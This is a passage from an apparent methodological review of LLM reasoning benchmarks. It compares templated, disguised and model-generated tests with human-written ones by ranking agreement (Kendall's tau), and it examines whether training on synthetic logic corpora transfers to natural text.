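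To block this, they swapped letters in each language's spelling. Random swaps would ruin many puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A solver has to notice that the vowels come in pairs, so the new spelling has to keep the pairs together. Specialists wrote separate rules for each problem. If a puzzle depends on the pairs p–b, t–d and k–g, each pair has to move as a unit, which allows 3! = 6 arrangements, including the original. If it mattered only which consonants are voiced, p, t, k and b, d, g could be shuffled separately, giving 3! × 3! = 36.

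The rules also preserve the spelling of words that give useful clues. For example, many contestants solved a puzzle about Taa, a language of southern Africa, by guessing that *bòkòsè* was a borrowed word for "box".

The benchmark has up to six disguised versions of each problem, for a total of 6,995 sub-questions. The best models scored about 0.59 on the originals and no more than 0.48 on the disguised versions. GPT-5 had the highest score on the disguised versions but got 0.31 on the hardest problems. Scores fell most for some widely spoken languages, by an average of 0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 0.57 for the Italian one.

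Models could have memorized the published solutions as well as the languages. Khouja and colleagues therefore tried five problems from 2025 that were not yet online:

| Model | Original spelling | Disguised spelling | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

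Five problems are very few, but all four models did worse, and they can't have memorized the solutions.

Khouja and colleagues also tested two explanations that SynthWorlds leaves open. They looked at tokenization by running a multilingual model, Aya 23 35B, with the foreign words split in different ways:

| How the words were split | Original spelling | Disguised spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.087 | 0.050 |
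| Dashes between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| One token per letter | 0.053 | 0.035 |

Splitting the words differently didn't improve the disguised scores, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenization alone doesn't explain the drop. This evidence is fairly weak, because the model could hardly solve the puzzles in any form and had little training on words split this way. With dashes, the disguise lowered the score by only 0.006, so normal tokenization may well be part of the original spelling's advantage, perhaps because it lets the model recognize familiar words.

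Their other test was better. They gave six of the easier problems to 172 people who spoke only English, half with the original spelling and half with disguised spelling. These people didn't know the languages, so the disguise couldn't stop them from using prior knowledge, yet their average score was 5.7 percentage points lower on the disguised versions (16.0% instead of 21.7%). Strange letter combinations on their own seem to make a puzzle harder.

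On the same six problems, Khouja and colleagues give two figures for the models' average drop, 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in an appendix, and report that reasoning models lost only about as much as the people did. If the human drop is a fair estimate of the effect of unfamiliar spelling, lost knowledge of the languages explains between 3 and 7 points of the models' average drop, and perhaps almost none of the reasoning models' drop. The human estimate is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and these languages are obscure, so knowledge probably matters more for Japanese or Italian. Still, a whole drop can't be attributed to lost knowledge without a human comparison like this one, and SynthWorlds has no human results.

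### Answering MuSiQue without its documents

Questions written in natural language have the same problem with memory. MuSiQue, a widely used set of multi-hop questions released in 2021, was supposed to be unanswerable without its documents. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B questions from MuSiQue and three other benchmarks, first with no documents and then with the results of a HippoRAG 2 search:

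| Benchmark | F1 without documents | F1 with search |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 26.1 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 42.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | 47.3 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | 6.0 | 12.9 |

The model's MuSiQue score without documents was more than half its score with them. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which Ho and colleagues generated from Wikidata and Wikipedia, searching with Contriever, an older method, gave a score of 41.9, slightly lower than the score without search.

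LV-Eval is the exception because it replaces keywords and phrases to stop models from answering from memory. Its low score without documents suggests that this works, but the test is also much harder, with only 124 questions drawn from very long texts. Without a version that keeps the original words, we can't tell how much of the low score comes from the replacements.

MuSiQue partly measures what a model remembers, so a templated test with invented names could rank models differently and still measure reasoning better. Two tests about real people and places could also produce similar rankings mainly because models that know more facts do better on both.

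## Whether templated tests rank models as natural ones do

A templated test can be useful even if its scores mean little by themselves. A developer choosing between two training methods only needs to know which is better, so a cheap generated test is enough if it ranks the two in the same order as a natural test does. Researchers use the term "concurrence" for the degree to which two benchmarks rank the same models or methods alike.

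### Counting agreements

A common measure of concurrence is Kendall's τ. It compares the models two at a time. If the two tests put C pairs of models in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Without ties, the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order.

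Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, tested five small open models on FOLIO, the logic problems written by experts, and on 5-hop PrOntoQA. These are the percentages correct when the models reasoned step by step without worked examples:

| Model | FOLIO | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 70.6 |
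| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.9 | 48.6 |

Five models make ten pairs, and FOLIO and PrOntoQA rank eight of them the same way. Both disagreements involve Phi-3-mini, which scores higher than Gemma and Llama 3.1 on FOLIO but lower than both on PrOntoQA. The concurrence is therefore (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

With only five models, a τ of 0.6 is weak evidence either way, since two random rankings would reach 0.6 or more about 12% of the time (14 of 120 possible orders). Changing the prompt can also reorder the models as much as changing the test does. Fang and colleagues also used ProofWriter, a templated set of rule-reasoning problems from 2021. On its open-world version, the rankings with and without three worked examples in the prompt also have a τ of 0.6.

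### Generated questions that ranked methods like SQuAD

The most encouraging evidence for generated tests comes from *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which compared 20 question-answering methods from 2016 to 2020 on 32 benchmarks. The study trained each method separately on each benchmark's training items, so its results rank methods rather than finished models.

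Their main point of reference was SQuAD, in which crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and each answer is a stretch of the passage. Its concurrence with five other human-written sets ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. Liu and colleagues treated anything above 0.8 as high, and several program-made tests reached that level:

| Test | How a program makes the items | Concurrence with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
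| Children's Book Test | Blanks out a word in a story | 0.85 and 0.88 (two versions) |
| LAMBADA | Blanks out the last word of a passage | 0.85 |
| ReCoRD | Blanks out a name in a statement about a news article | 0.79 |
| bAbI | Simulates people moving around and asks where they are | Low |
| FuzzySyntheticQA | Blanks out a word among random words | High only for methods without pretraining |
| WikidataSyntheticQA | Strings together Wikidata triples and blanks out one element | High |

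ReCoRD excludes every item that a strong method without pretraining (earlier training on large amounts of general text) could answer. This seems to have scrambled the ranking of the weaker methods, while the stronger ones stayed in roughly the same order as on SQuAD. The filters for guessable questions described in earlier sections could have the same effect.

Most methods scored either almost perfectly or near chance on bAbI, so it could hardly rank them. Liu and colleagues then built the last two tests in the table to find out what a test needs in order to rank methods as SQuAD does.

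A FuzzySyntheticQA passage is 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 68,429. To make a question, the program copies up to ten words around the answer and blanks out the answer. It then swaps some of the copied words for related ones, slightly shuffles the word order and drops about a fifth of the words. This produces questions such as "Pigs corncrake XXXXX 286 airmanship Kition". Answering them takes only approximate word matching, yet the test ranked methods without pretraining in much the same order as SQuAD did. Pretraining did not improve results on FuzzySyntheticQA, although it helped greatly on SQuAD.

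The WikidataSyntheticQA generator takes 50 triples from around a well-connected entity and prints them as fragments such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". The question may use another name for the same thing, reverse the relation, or replace an entity with its category. For example, the answer to "Human XXXXX The River City" is "birthplace". Methods with and without pretraining ranked much as they did on SQuAD. The alternative names were essential, because without them every method scored almost perfectly.

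A developer who had used FuzzySyntheticQA to choose between two methods without pretraining would usually have picked the one that scored higher on SQuAD. But a score of 80% on FuzzySyntheticQA would not measure understanding, since the passages have no meaning. High concurrence is a reason to trust a test's ranking of methods similar to those already compared, but not to treat its scores as measures of reasoning. In this case it also casts some doubt on SQuAD, where methods may have scored well through the same word matching.

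A newer test suggests that generated questions can also rank prompted language models reasonably well. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ordering, fill-in-the-blank and prediction tasks made from the text of scientific papers. The tasks' model rankings had a Spearman correlation of up to 0.70 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's τ on the same data.

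### Low agreement on compositional tests

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) got much less encouraging results for compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. A program generated two of their four datasets, SCAN and COGS. In SCAN, a model turns commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a list of actions, and in COGS it turns English sentences into logical formulas. The other two datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, contain questions written by people, and a model has to translate these into database queries.

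They divided the datasets into training and test items in 18 ways, for example by putting only long items in the test. They then compared how these 18 tests ranked six methods:

| Tests compared | Average τ | Pairs of methods in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two human-written tests | 0.54 | 77% |
| Two program-made tests | 0.22 | 61% |
| One of each | 0.19 | 60% |
| The same test after retraining | 0.76 | 88% |

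Chance alone would put 50% of pairs in the same order, so the program-made tests were poor predictors of rankings on the human-written ones. Agreement was also low between tests aimed at the same kind of generalization. Tests that held out long items, each built from a different dataset, had an average concurrence of only 0.16.

Replacing familiar words with nonsense can also change both models' scores and their ranking. When Sun and colleagues replaced words in GeoQuery, COGS and SCAN with made-up strings, the pretrained models did much worse while the others hardly changed. On GeoQuery's standard test, the original and altered versions had a concurrence of 0.69 or 0.54, depending on how the researchers made the strings.

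### Why the two studies disagree

The tasks explain part of the difference. Nearly every test in the first study requires finding an answer in a passage, so a method that better matches questions to text improves on almost all of them. The compositional tests require different kinds of output. Even the human-written ones had a concurrence of only 0.54 with one another, so a program-made test can hardly agree closely with them as a group.

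Another part is the spread of the methods. Liu and colleagues had ten methods with pretraining, which all scored at least 81.5% on SQuAD, and ten without it, which scored at most 73.0%. Of the 190 possible pairs, 100 contain one method from each group. Suppose a test could detect pretraining but ordered the methods within each group at random. It would get those 100 pairs right and about half of the other 90, so its concurrence with SQuAD would be

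τ = (145 − 45) / 190 = 0.53.

That is about the average for two human-written tests in the compositional study, even though it comes from a test that detects only one difference between methods. The actual agreement in the first study was higher. For the version of the Children's Book Test that blanks out names, the published scores give a τ of 0.82 among pretrained methods and 0.69 among the others, compared with 0.88 for all 20.

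The methods in the compositional study often had almost the same scores. On COGS's standard test, five of the six scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. On a SCAN test of new commands with "jump", T5 scored 95.0% and the other five scored 0.4% or less. Ten of the 15 pairs in that SCAN ranking compare those five with each other, so most of the ranking is noise.

Sun and colleagues checked whether very easy or very hard tests explained the low agreement and found almost no correlation between average score and concurrence (0.026). But an average can hide how many methods failed a test. Five methods failed the "jump" test almost completely, yet the average score was 16%, which suggests a hard but usable test.

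The contrast between human-written and program-made tests also depends heavily on SCAN, which supplied eight of the ten program-made tests. Of the four datasets, COGS, the other program-made one, had the highest average concurrence with the rest (0.36). The results may therefore reflect SCAN more than generated tests in general.

WikidataSyntheticQA also had an advantage over SCAN and COGS, because its designers were looking for a test that would agree with SQuAD. It shows that such a test is possible, but a generated test that nobody has adjusted in this way may agree much less. The evidence would be stronger if a test adjusted using one set of methods also agreed with SQuAD on other methods.

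### Current models on FOLIO and templated sets

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, ran five recent models on about 200 items each from FOLIO, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and ProverQA. In ProverQA, a language model words the problems while a theorem prover checks the reasoning chains, as *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) explains. The table gives percentages correct when the models wrote only a label:

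| Model | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.9 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6 | 71.0 | 89.8 | 100 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.1 | 71.9 | 83.6 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 79.1 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.0 | 49.0 | 53.3 | 76.0 |
| Average | 80.0 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 95.2 |
| Concurrence with FOLIO (τ) | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The absolute scores are hard to interpret as amounts of logical ability, since GPT-5 Nano gets 59.0%, 79.1%, 96.4% or 100% depending on the test. Templated problems aren't always easier than human-written ones. The templated items from ProverQA's hard section need six to nine steps, and every model did worse on them than on FOLIO.

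ProverQA seems to rank the models most like FOLIO, but the FOLIO ranking is fragile. The top three models answered 155, 154 and 153 of its 182 questions correctly, so two questions separate first place from third. When the models wrote a short chain of reasoning before answering, ProverQA's concurrence with FOLIO fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and ProofWriter's from 0.4 to −0.2. Because the values change this much with the prompt, none of them is a reliable property of the tests.

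Human-written questions can have faulty labels too. Canoğlu and Qara left out 22 FOLIO items that earlier researchers had found to be wrong, about 11% of the validation set. If a study keeps these items, a model can lose points on FOLIO for correct reasoning, which makes the gap between FOLIO and a solver-labeled test look bigger than it is.

### What a ceiling does to a ranking

Four of the five models scored 100% on PrOntoQA, so six of the ten pairs of models are ties. The other four pairs all include Gemini, and their rankings match those on FOLIO. PrOntoQA therefore identifies Gemini as the weakest model but can't distinguish the other four.

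Models that tie at 100% can still differ in accuracy. A model that gets one problem in 200 wrong on average has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a 200-item test (0.995²⁰⁰). A single error can also move a model several places in the ranking. DeepSeek got one item wrong when it reasoned before answering, which moved it from a tie for first place to fourth.

The same test did separate the small models that Fang and colleagues used, whose scores ranged from 48.6% to 87.4%. A test's concurrence with natural tests thus depends partly on which models are tested, and it can vanish as models improve. According to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, the released PrOntoQA items stop at 4 to 5 hops because the generator draws its categories from 17 names. Longer chains would make the test harder, but designers would have to check again whether it agrees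 with natural tests.

### Tests written by language models

Many researchers now have a language model write the questions instead of filling templates. These questions sound more natural, but they may not rank models as natural tests do. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (on the implications of negation) and DROP (on reasoning about quantities). They kept only questions that one of them judged valid and whose answer at least two of three people agreed on.

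| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. On a stricter measure, which requires correct answers to the same question about four versions of a passage, Llama and Qwen scored lower on the generated CondaQA. In a separate comparison, 16 language researchers mostly preferred the generated material, which followed the guidelines more closely. Gill and colleagues suspect it did so because it was simpler.

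A study of generated versions of CondaQA and DROP concludes that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. The CondaQA results support this, since GPT-4o went from last place to first and the concurrence was −0.2. But the generated DROP was 17 to 24 points easier and still put the five models in the same order. A test can therefore be far too easy and still rank models well, as long as the scores aren't close to the maximum.

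Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, found better agreement on a larger scale. They had several language models write multiple-choice questions from passages in 12 existing datasets, then compared these questions with lightly reworded versions of the human-written ones. Accuracy on the generated questions correlated with accuracy on the human-written ones at 0.743.

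Each point in that correlation is one model on one dataset, so part of it may reflect the fact that some datasets are hard for all models. Comparing average scores across datasets is more relevant to ranking, and this gave a Spearman correlation of 0.907. But the models ranged from about 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and such a wide range makes agreement easier. With open-ended questions, the rank correlation was only 0.61.

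The correlation depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. Questions by Llama 4 Maverick gave a correlation of 0.82 in accuracy, while those by GPT-4.1-mini gave only 0.28. GPT-4.1-mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. The rank correlation for its questions was still 0.75, so the small differences between these high scores contained some information.

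Agreement can also depend on what a researcher compares. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports that generated and human questions ranked different settings for a search system similarly, but ranked the language models that wrote the answers differently. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions, and they may have favored its own style. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that search systems tended to score higher on generated queries than on real ones, although the rankings agreed moderately to well.

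### Separating a shared ability from model size

Two tests can rank models alike simply because bigger models do better on both. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and questions about sports. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that was predictable from the model's number of parameters.

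The standard formula for a partial correlation shows how this works. If two tests have a correlation of r with each other and each has a correlation of s with size, the correlation that remains after accounting for size is

(r − s²) / (1 − s²).

With r = 0.64 and s = 0.55, the result is 0.48, which matches Kearns's figure. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but far from all. The rest could come from shared abilities, similar training data or a common answer format.

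Kearns then proposes a fuller method, the structured capabilities model. Like the factor models that psychologists use for intelligence tests, it treats each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to the task. It adds the assumption that the abilities themselves depend partly on model size. It also rescales the scores using

log((score − chance) / (1 − score)),

where the score and the guessing rate are fractions. This stretches out differences near the ceiling. On a two-choice test, the step from 98% to 99% counts about nine times as much as the step from 75% to 76%.

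In an ordinary factor model, a single ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the new model, three abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The evidence is weak for Kearns's claim that the original dominant factor was due to model size. A version that rescaled the scores and left out size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so rescaling alone seems to have been enough to produce it. Size still predicted 38% to 55% of the variation in each of the three main abilities. The new model predicted scores on left-out tasks slightly better than an earlier method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

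The simpler step of removing the effect of size could still be useful for templated tests. Researchers could give many models of known size a templated logic test, a human-written one such as FOLIO and a trivia quiz. If the templated test measures reasoning, its scores should still agree more closely with FOLIO than with the quiz after researchers correct for size. This would work only for models whose size is public, which excludes most commercial ones. The models would also have to be weak enough that they don't all score 100%.

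## Whether training on templates improves natural reasoning

Researchers can look for a skill that two tests share by correcting for model size, or by training a model on templated items and then testing it on text that people wrote. If training raises the model's score by more than better answer formatting can explain, the two tasks probably share a skill that the model can learn.

If training on templates improves a model's natural reasoning, that does not show that template scores predict natural reasoning scores. Practicing one task can improve performance on another even when scores on the first are a poor way to rank models on the second. A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret, because a model that already has a skill gains little from practicing it.

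### Rules in people's own words

Clark and colleagues trained models on template sentences and reported that what they learned carried over to rules in more natural language. For this test, crowdworkers reworded facts and rules from 2,000 of the generated worlds, which came with 40,000 questions. *ProofWriter* (2020), a follow-up, gives examples of the rewording, such as "Bob is cold" becoming "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold".

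The models had also trained on reworded items before the test, so a high score doesn't show that templates alone prepared them. The crowdworkers changed only the wording; a program had still chosen the facts and rules, and the text still stated every premise.

*AbductionRules* (2022) argues that reworded items prepare models for natural text much better than templates do, but take a lot of human labor. Later results cast doubt on the first claim. In *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) trained the language model T5 on one set of problems, gave it 300 examples from a second set, and tested it on that second set. The table shows how often it got both the answer and the proof right. FLD is their own generated corpus, which uses about ten rules of inference, while Clark and colleagues' items use two.

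| First trained on | Tested on reworded items | Tested on FLD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.3% | 54.7% |
| Clark and colleagues' template items | 91.3% | 54.5% |
| Clark and colleagues' reworded items | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| FLD | 72.9% | 79.1% |

Training on templates brought T5 within 3 points of the model trained on people's wording. But neither kind of training helped with FLD. New wording seems to have been a much smaller obstacle than new rules of inference.

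### Arguments about relatives and shampoo

In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) used a wider range of natural tests. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 on short, valid arguments they had generated about subjects such as relatives, football fans and shampoo buyers. The corpus has 71 forms of argument, but some of the models were trained on only three: modus ponens, contraposition (from "every A is a B" to "anything that is not a B is not an A") and the chaining of two general statements.

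One test used an argument written by hand: "Every philosopher is mortal. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes..." The largest model completed it with "is not a philosopher" in all 100 attempts after training on the three argument forms, but only twice without that training. The smallest model wrote the correct ending only twice even after training, and once wrote that Hermes "is not an infrequent user of Neutrogena shampoo". The training helped only the model that already had a better command of language, although a single argument is weak evidence.

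Betz and colleagues then tried four existing benchmarks without any further training:

| Benchmark | Task | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE diagnostics | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | Gains of 5 to 17 points |
| SNLI | The same, with sentences about everyday scenes | Gains of up to 8 points for the two smaller models, a loss for the largest |
| Argument Reasoning Comprehension | Choose an argument's missing premise | None |
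| LogiQA | Answer questions from China's civil service exam | None |

The training arguments stated all their premises, so the models got no practice at finding a missing one. LogiQA was also so hard at the time that a small improvement in GPT-2's reasoning might not have shown. The best system, which had trained on LogiQA itself, got 35% on questions with four options.

Some of the gain on the GLUE diagnostics may come from the scoring method. Betz and colleagues put phrases such as "Therefore" and "This rules out that" between the two sentences in each pair and measured how much each phrase made the second sentence more likely. The training texts were full of similar phrases, such as "So, necessarily". Betz and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A model trained on invalid arguments with the same phrases would have been a useful comparison.

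### Corpora built from formal logic

Morishita and colleagues built FLD from the axioms of first-order logic, a small set of rules from which every other valid rule in that logic follows. The content of each problem is random, so it may be about a hamburger or an earthquake. They expected training on the axioms to prepare a model for any kind of deduction.

Their natural test was EntailmentBank, for which people wrote the proofs. T5 trained on a generated corpus first and then on EntailmentBank itself. These are the percentages of fully correct proofs:

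| First trained on | Relevant facts only | With distractors | Facts from a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.8 | 31.2 | 6.2 |
| Clark and colleagues' items | 39.4 | 32.0 | 8.2 |
| FLD | 39.2 | 32.6 | 8.3 |

The gains were only 1 to 3 points, and FLD did no better than the two-rule corpus. Morishita and colleagues suggest that people's proofs take large steps, each of which would take many small steps to build from axioms, and T5 was still bad at long proofs.

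The same team got larger gains with bigger models and a more varied corpus. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 100,000 generated proofs and tested them on 31 benchmarks:

| Benchmarks | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
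| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Programming | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Natural language inference | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Other tasks, such as science questions | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |

The largest gain is in logic, but it is weak evidence about natural text because at least four of the nine logic benchmarks are mostly or entirely program-generated. On one of them, AbductionRules, the 70B model rose from 84.0% to 95.7%. The same model gained less on human-written sentence pairs, rising 3.2 points on RTE and 1.5 on MNLI and falling 0.3 on SNLI.

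Some of the gains may not have come from better logic. Training the 70B model on PARARULE Plus, an older templated corpus, raised its programming score by 3.0 points but changed its scores in the other four groups by no more than 0.3. Since the model learned so little logic from that corpus, some of the 6.2-point gain in programming may be a side effect of extra training. On BIG-Bench Hard, the 70B model gained 10.7 points when it reasoned in writing without worked examples, but only 1.5 when it had three. The examples show what an answer should look like, so the larger gain probably includes better formatting.

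Morishita and colleagues also trained the 8B model on versions of the corpus that each lacked one feature:

| Corpus | Logic | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No logic training | 42.8 | 60.7 |
| Full corpus | 52.2 | 61.5 |
| Vocabulary of 100 words instead of about 100,000 | 52.2 | 59.4 |
| No distractors | 49.9 | 59.3 |
| 2 rules of inference instead of about 50 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| Proofs of one step only | 51.5 | 59.5 |
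| One wording for each kind of formula | 52.2 | 59.5 |

Distractors and varied rules mattered most for logic, but training without distractors still raised the score by 7.1 points, compared with 9.4 for the full version. Long proofs added little. A large vocabulary and varied wording made no difference to the logic score, although Morishita and colleagues call every feature indispensable. They defend those two partly by citing the other tasks, where the score fell by about 2 points whichever feature they removed. Because the drop was about the same each time, it may have some cause other than the missing feature.

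Training on made-up facts can also damage what a model already knows. Morishita and colleagues used a training method that keeps the weights close to their original values. Without this method, the models did worse than models with no logic training.

### Reinforcement learning on fictional worlds

In these experiments, the models learned to imitate text that a program had written. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They started with four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on 10,000 items from each of four generators:

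| Generator | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PhantomWiki | Follow family ties and friendships through a set of articles | 1 to 9 hops |
| GSM-Infinite | Solve arithmetic word problems | 2 to 20 operations |
| Family puzzles | Name the relationship between two members of a family tree | 3 to 20 people |
| Knights-and-knaves puzzles | Work out who tells the truth and who lies | 2 to 6 people |

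PhantomWiki generates a fictional universe of people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies. It uses templates to write an article about each person and builds questions by nesting phrases, as in "Who is the friend of the child of Alvaro Smock?" A logic program then finds every correct answer. For this study, each universe had 25 people and 330 questions. The model was given all 25 articles with each question, so it had to find and combine facts but not search for documents.

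During training, most of the models wrote 16 answers to each question. If answer i gets a reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so a generator that can set the difficulty is useful.

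Kabra and colleagues tested the models on 500 questions from each of five multi-hop sets, with the necessary documents and some irrelevant ones in the prompt. After training on PhantomWiki, the F1 scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by 56% to 131%. These percentages are relative to low starting scores of 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue, but they still imply final scores of at least 0.56 and 0.22. Qwen3-1.7B, which is almost three times as large, scored 0.59 on HotpotQA without this training.

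Everyone in PhantomWiki is fictional, so the model could not have learned any facts for these tests from it. The model also improved on new fictional universes and on questions with more hops than any it had trained on.

### Format or reasoning

A model can also gain points by learning to present its answer properly. To measure this, Kabra and colleagues trained copies of the models with a reward just for putting the answer between the required tags, whether or not it was right. The F1 scores before and after this training were:

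| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.27 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.20 |

Qwen2.5 had mostly been losing points for its format. The other models already used the tags, so Kabra and colleagues attribute all of those models' improvement on the natural tests to a better ability to combine facts. This is mostly convincing for Qwen3-0.6B but less so for Qwen3-1.7B, which rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on HotpotQA after training on GSM-Infinite. Format training alone produced more than half of that gain, raising the score to 0.64.

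Besides the tags, answer length affects the score, because F1 gives less credit to long answers. If the correct answer is "Yoko Ono" and a model puts a ten-word sentence containing that name between the tags, it scores 0.33. Unlike rewarding tags, rewarding correct answers teaches a model to be brief. This effect may be small because the worked examples in the prompt already had short answers.

The models' written reasoning provides better evidence. MuSiQue includes the correct answer to each intermediate step, and these answers appeared more often in Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning as training went on. Shorter final answers can't explain this increase, but longer reasoning could, because a model that wrote more would also mention more of the right names.

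### High template scores without transfer

GSM-Infinite supplies written solutions, so Kabra and colleagues could compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce those solutions:

| Model | Training on GSM-Infinite | GSM-Infinite accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4% | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supervised | 77.4% | 0.400 |
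| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement | 64.5% | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5% | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supervised | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement | 85.3% | 0.666 |

The supervised version of the larger model gained 64 points on the templated test and lost about 2 on HotpotQA. The supervised version of the smaller model scored 13 points higher than the reinforcement version on the templated test but lower on HotpotQA. Of the 15 pairs these six models make, 11 rank in the same order on both tests, a concurrence of 0.47. Training on templates can therefore improve natural reasoning even when the templated score is an unreliable guide to which model reasons better.

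Kabra and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning fails to teach models to combine facts. This is too broad because they used only one generator, and its solutions are in an odd style ("Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2"). Reproducing them is poor practice for reading encyclopedia articles. Morishita and colleagues' Llama models also learned from written solutions, and they improved on several kinds of natural text. On SimpleLogic, written steps even stopped models from doing well on one sampler and badly on another.

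The benefit also depends on the starting model. Two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved less consistently. The cause is unclear because they were already good at the tests, and Kabra and colleagues also had to train them with less suitable settings because of limited memory.

Models trained on 10,000 natural questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue consistently did better than those trained on PhantomWiki, and each training set helped most on its own test. Templates can still generate unlimited questions for free, although models learn less from each one.

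### How natural the tests are

Kabra and colleagues describe all five of their test sets as real-world benchmarks, but 2WikiMultihopQA is itself a templated test. Ho and colleagues made four types:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | Why did the founder of Versus die? |
| Comparison | 57,989 | Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins? |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? |
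| Inference | 7,478 | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? |

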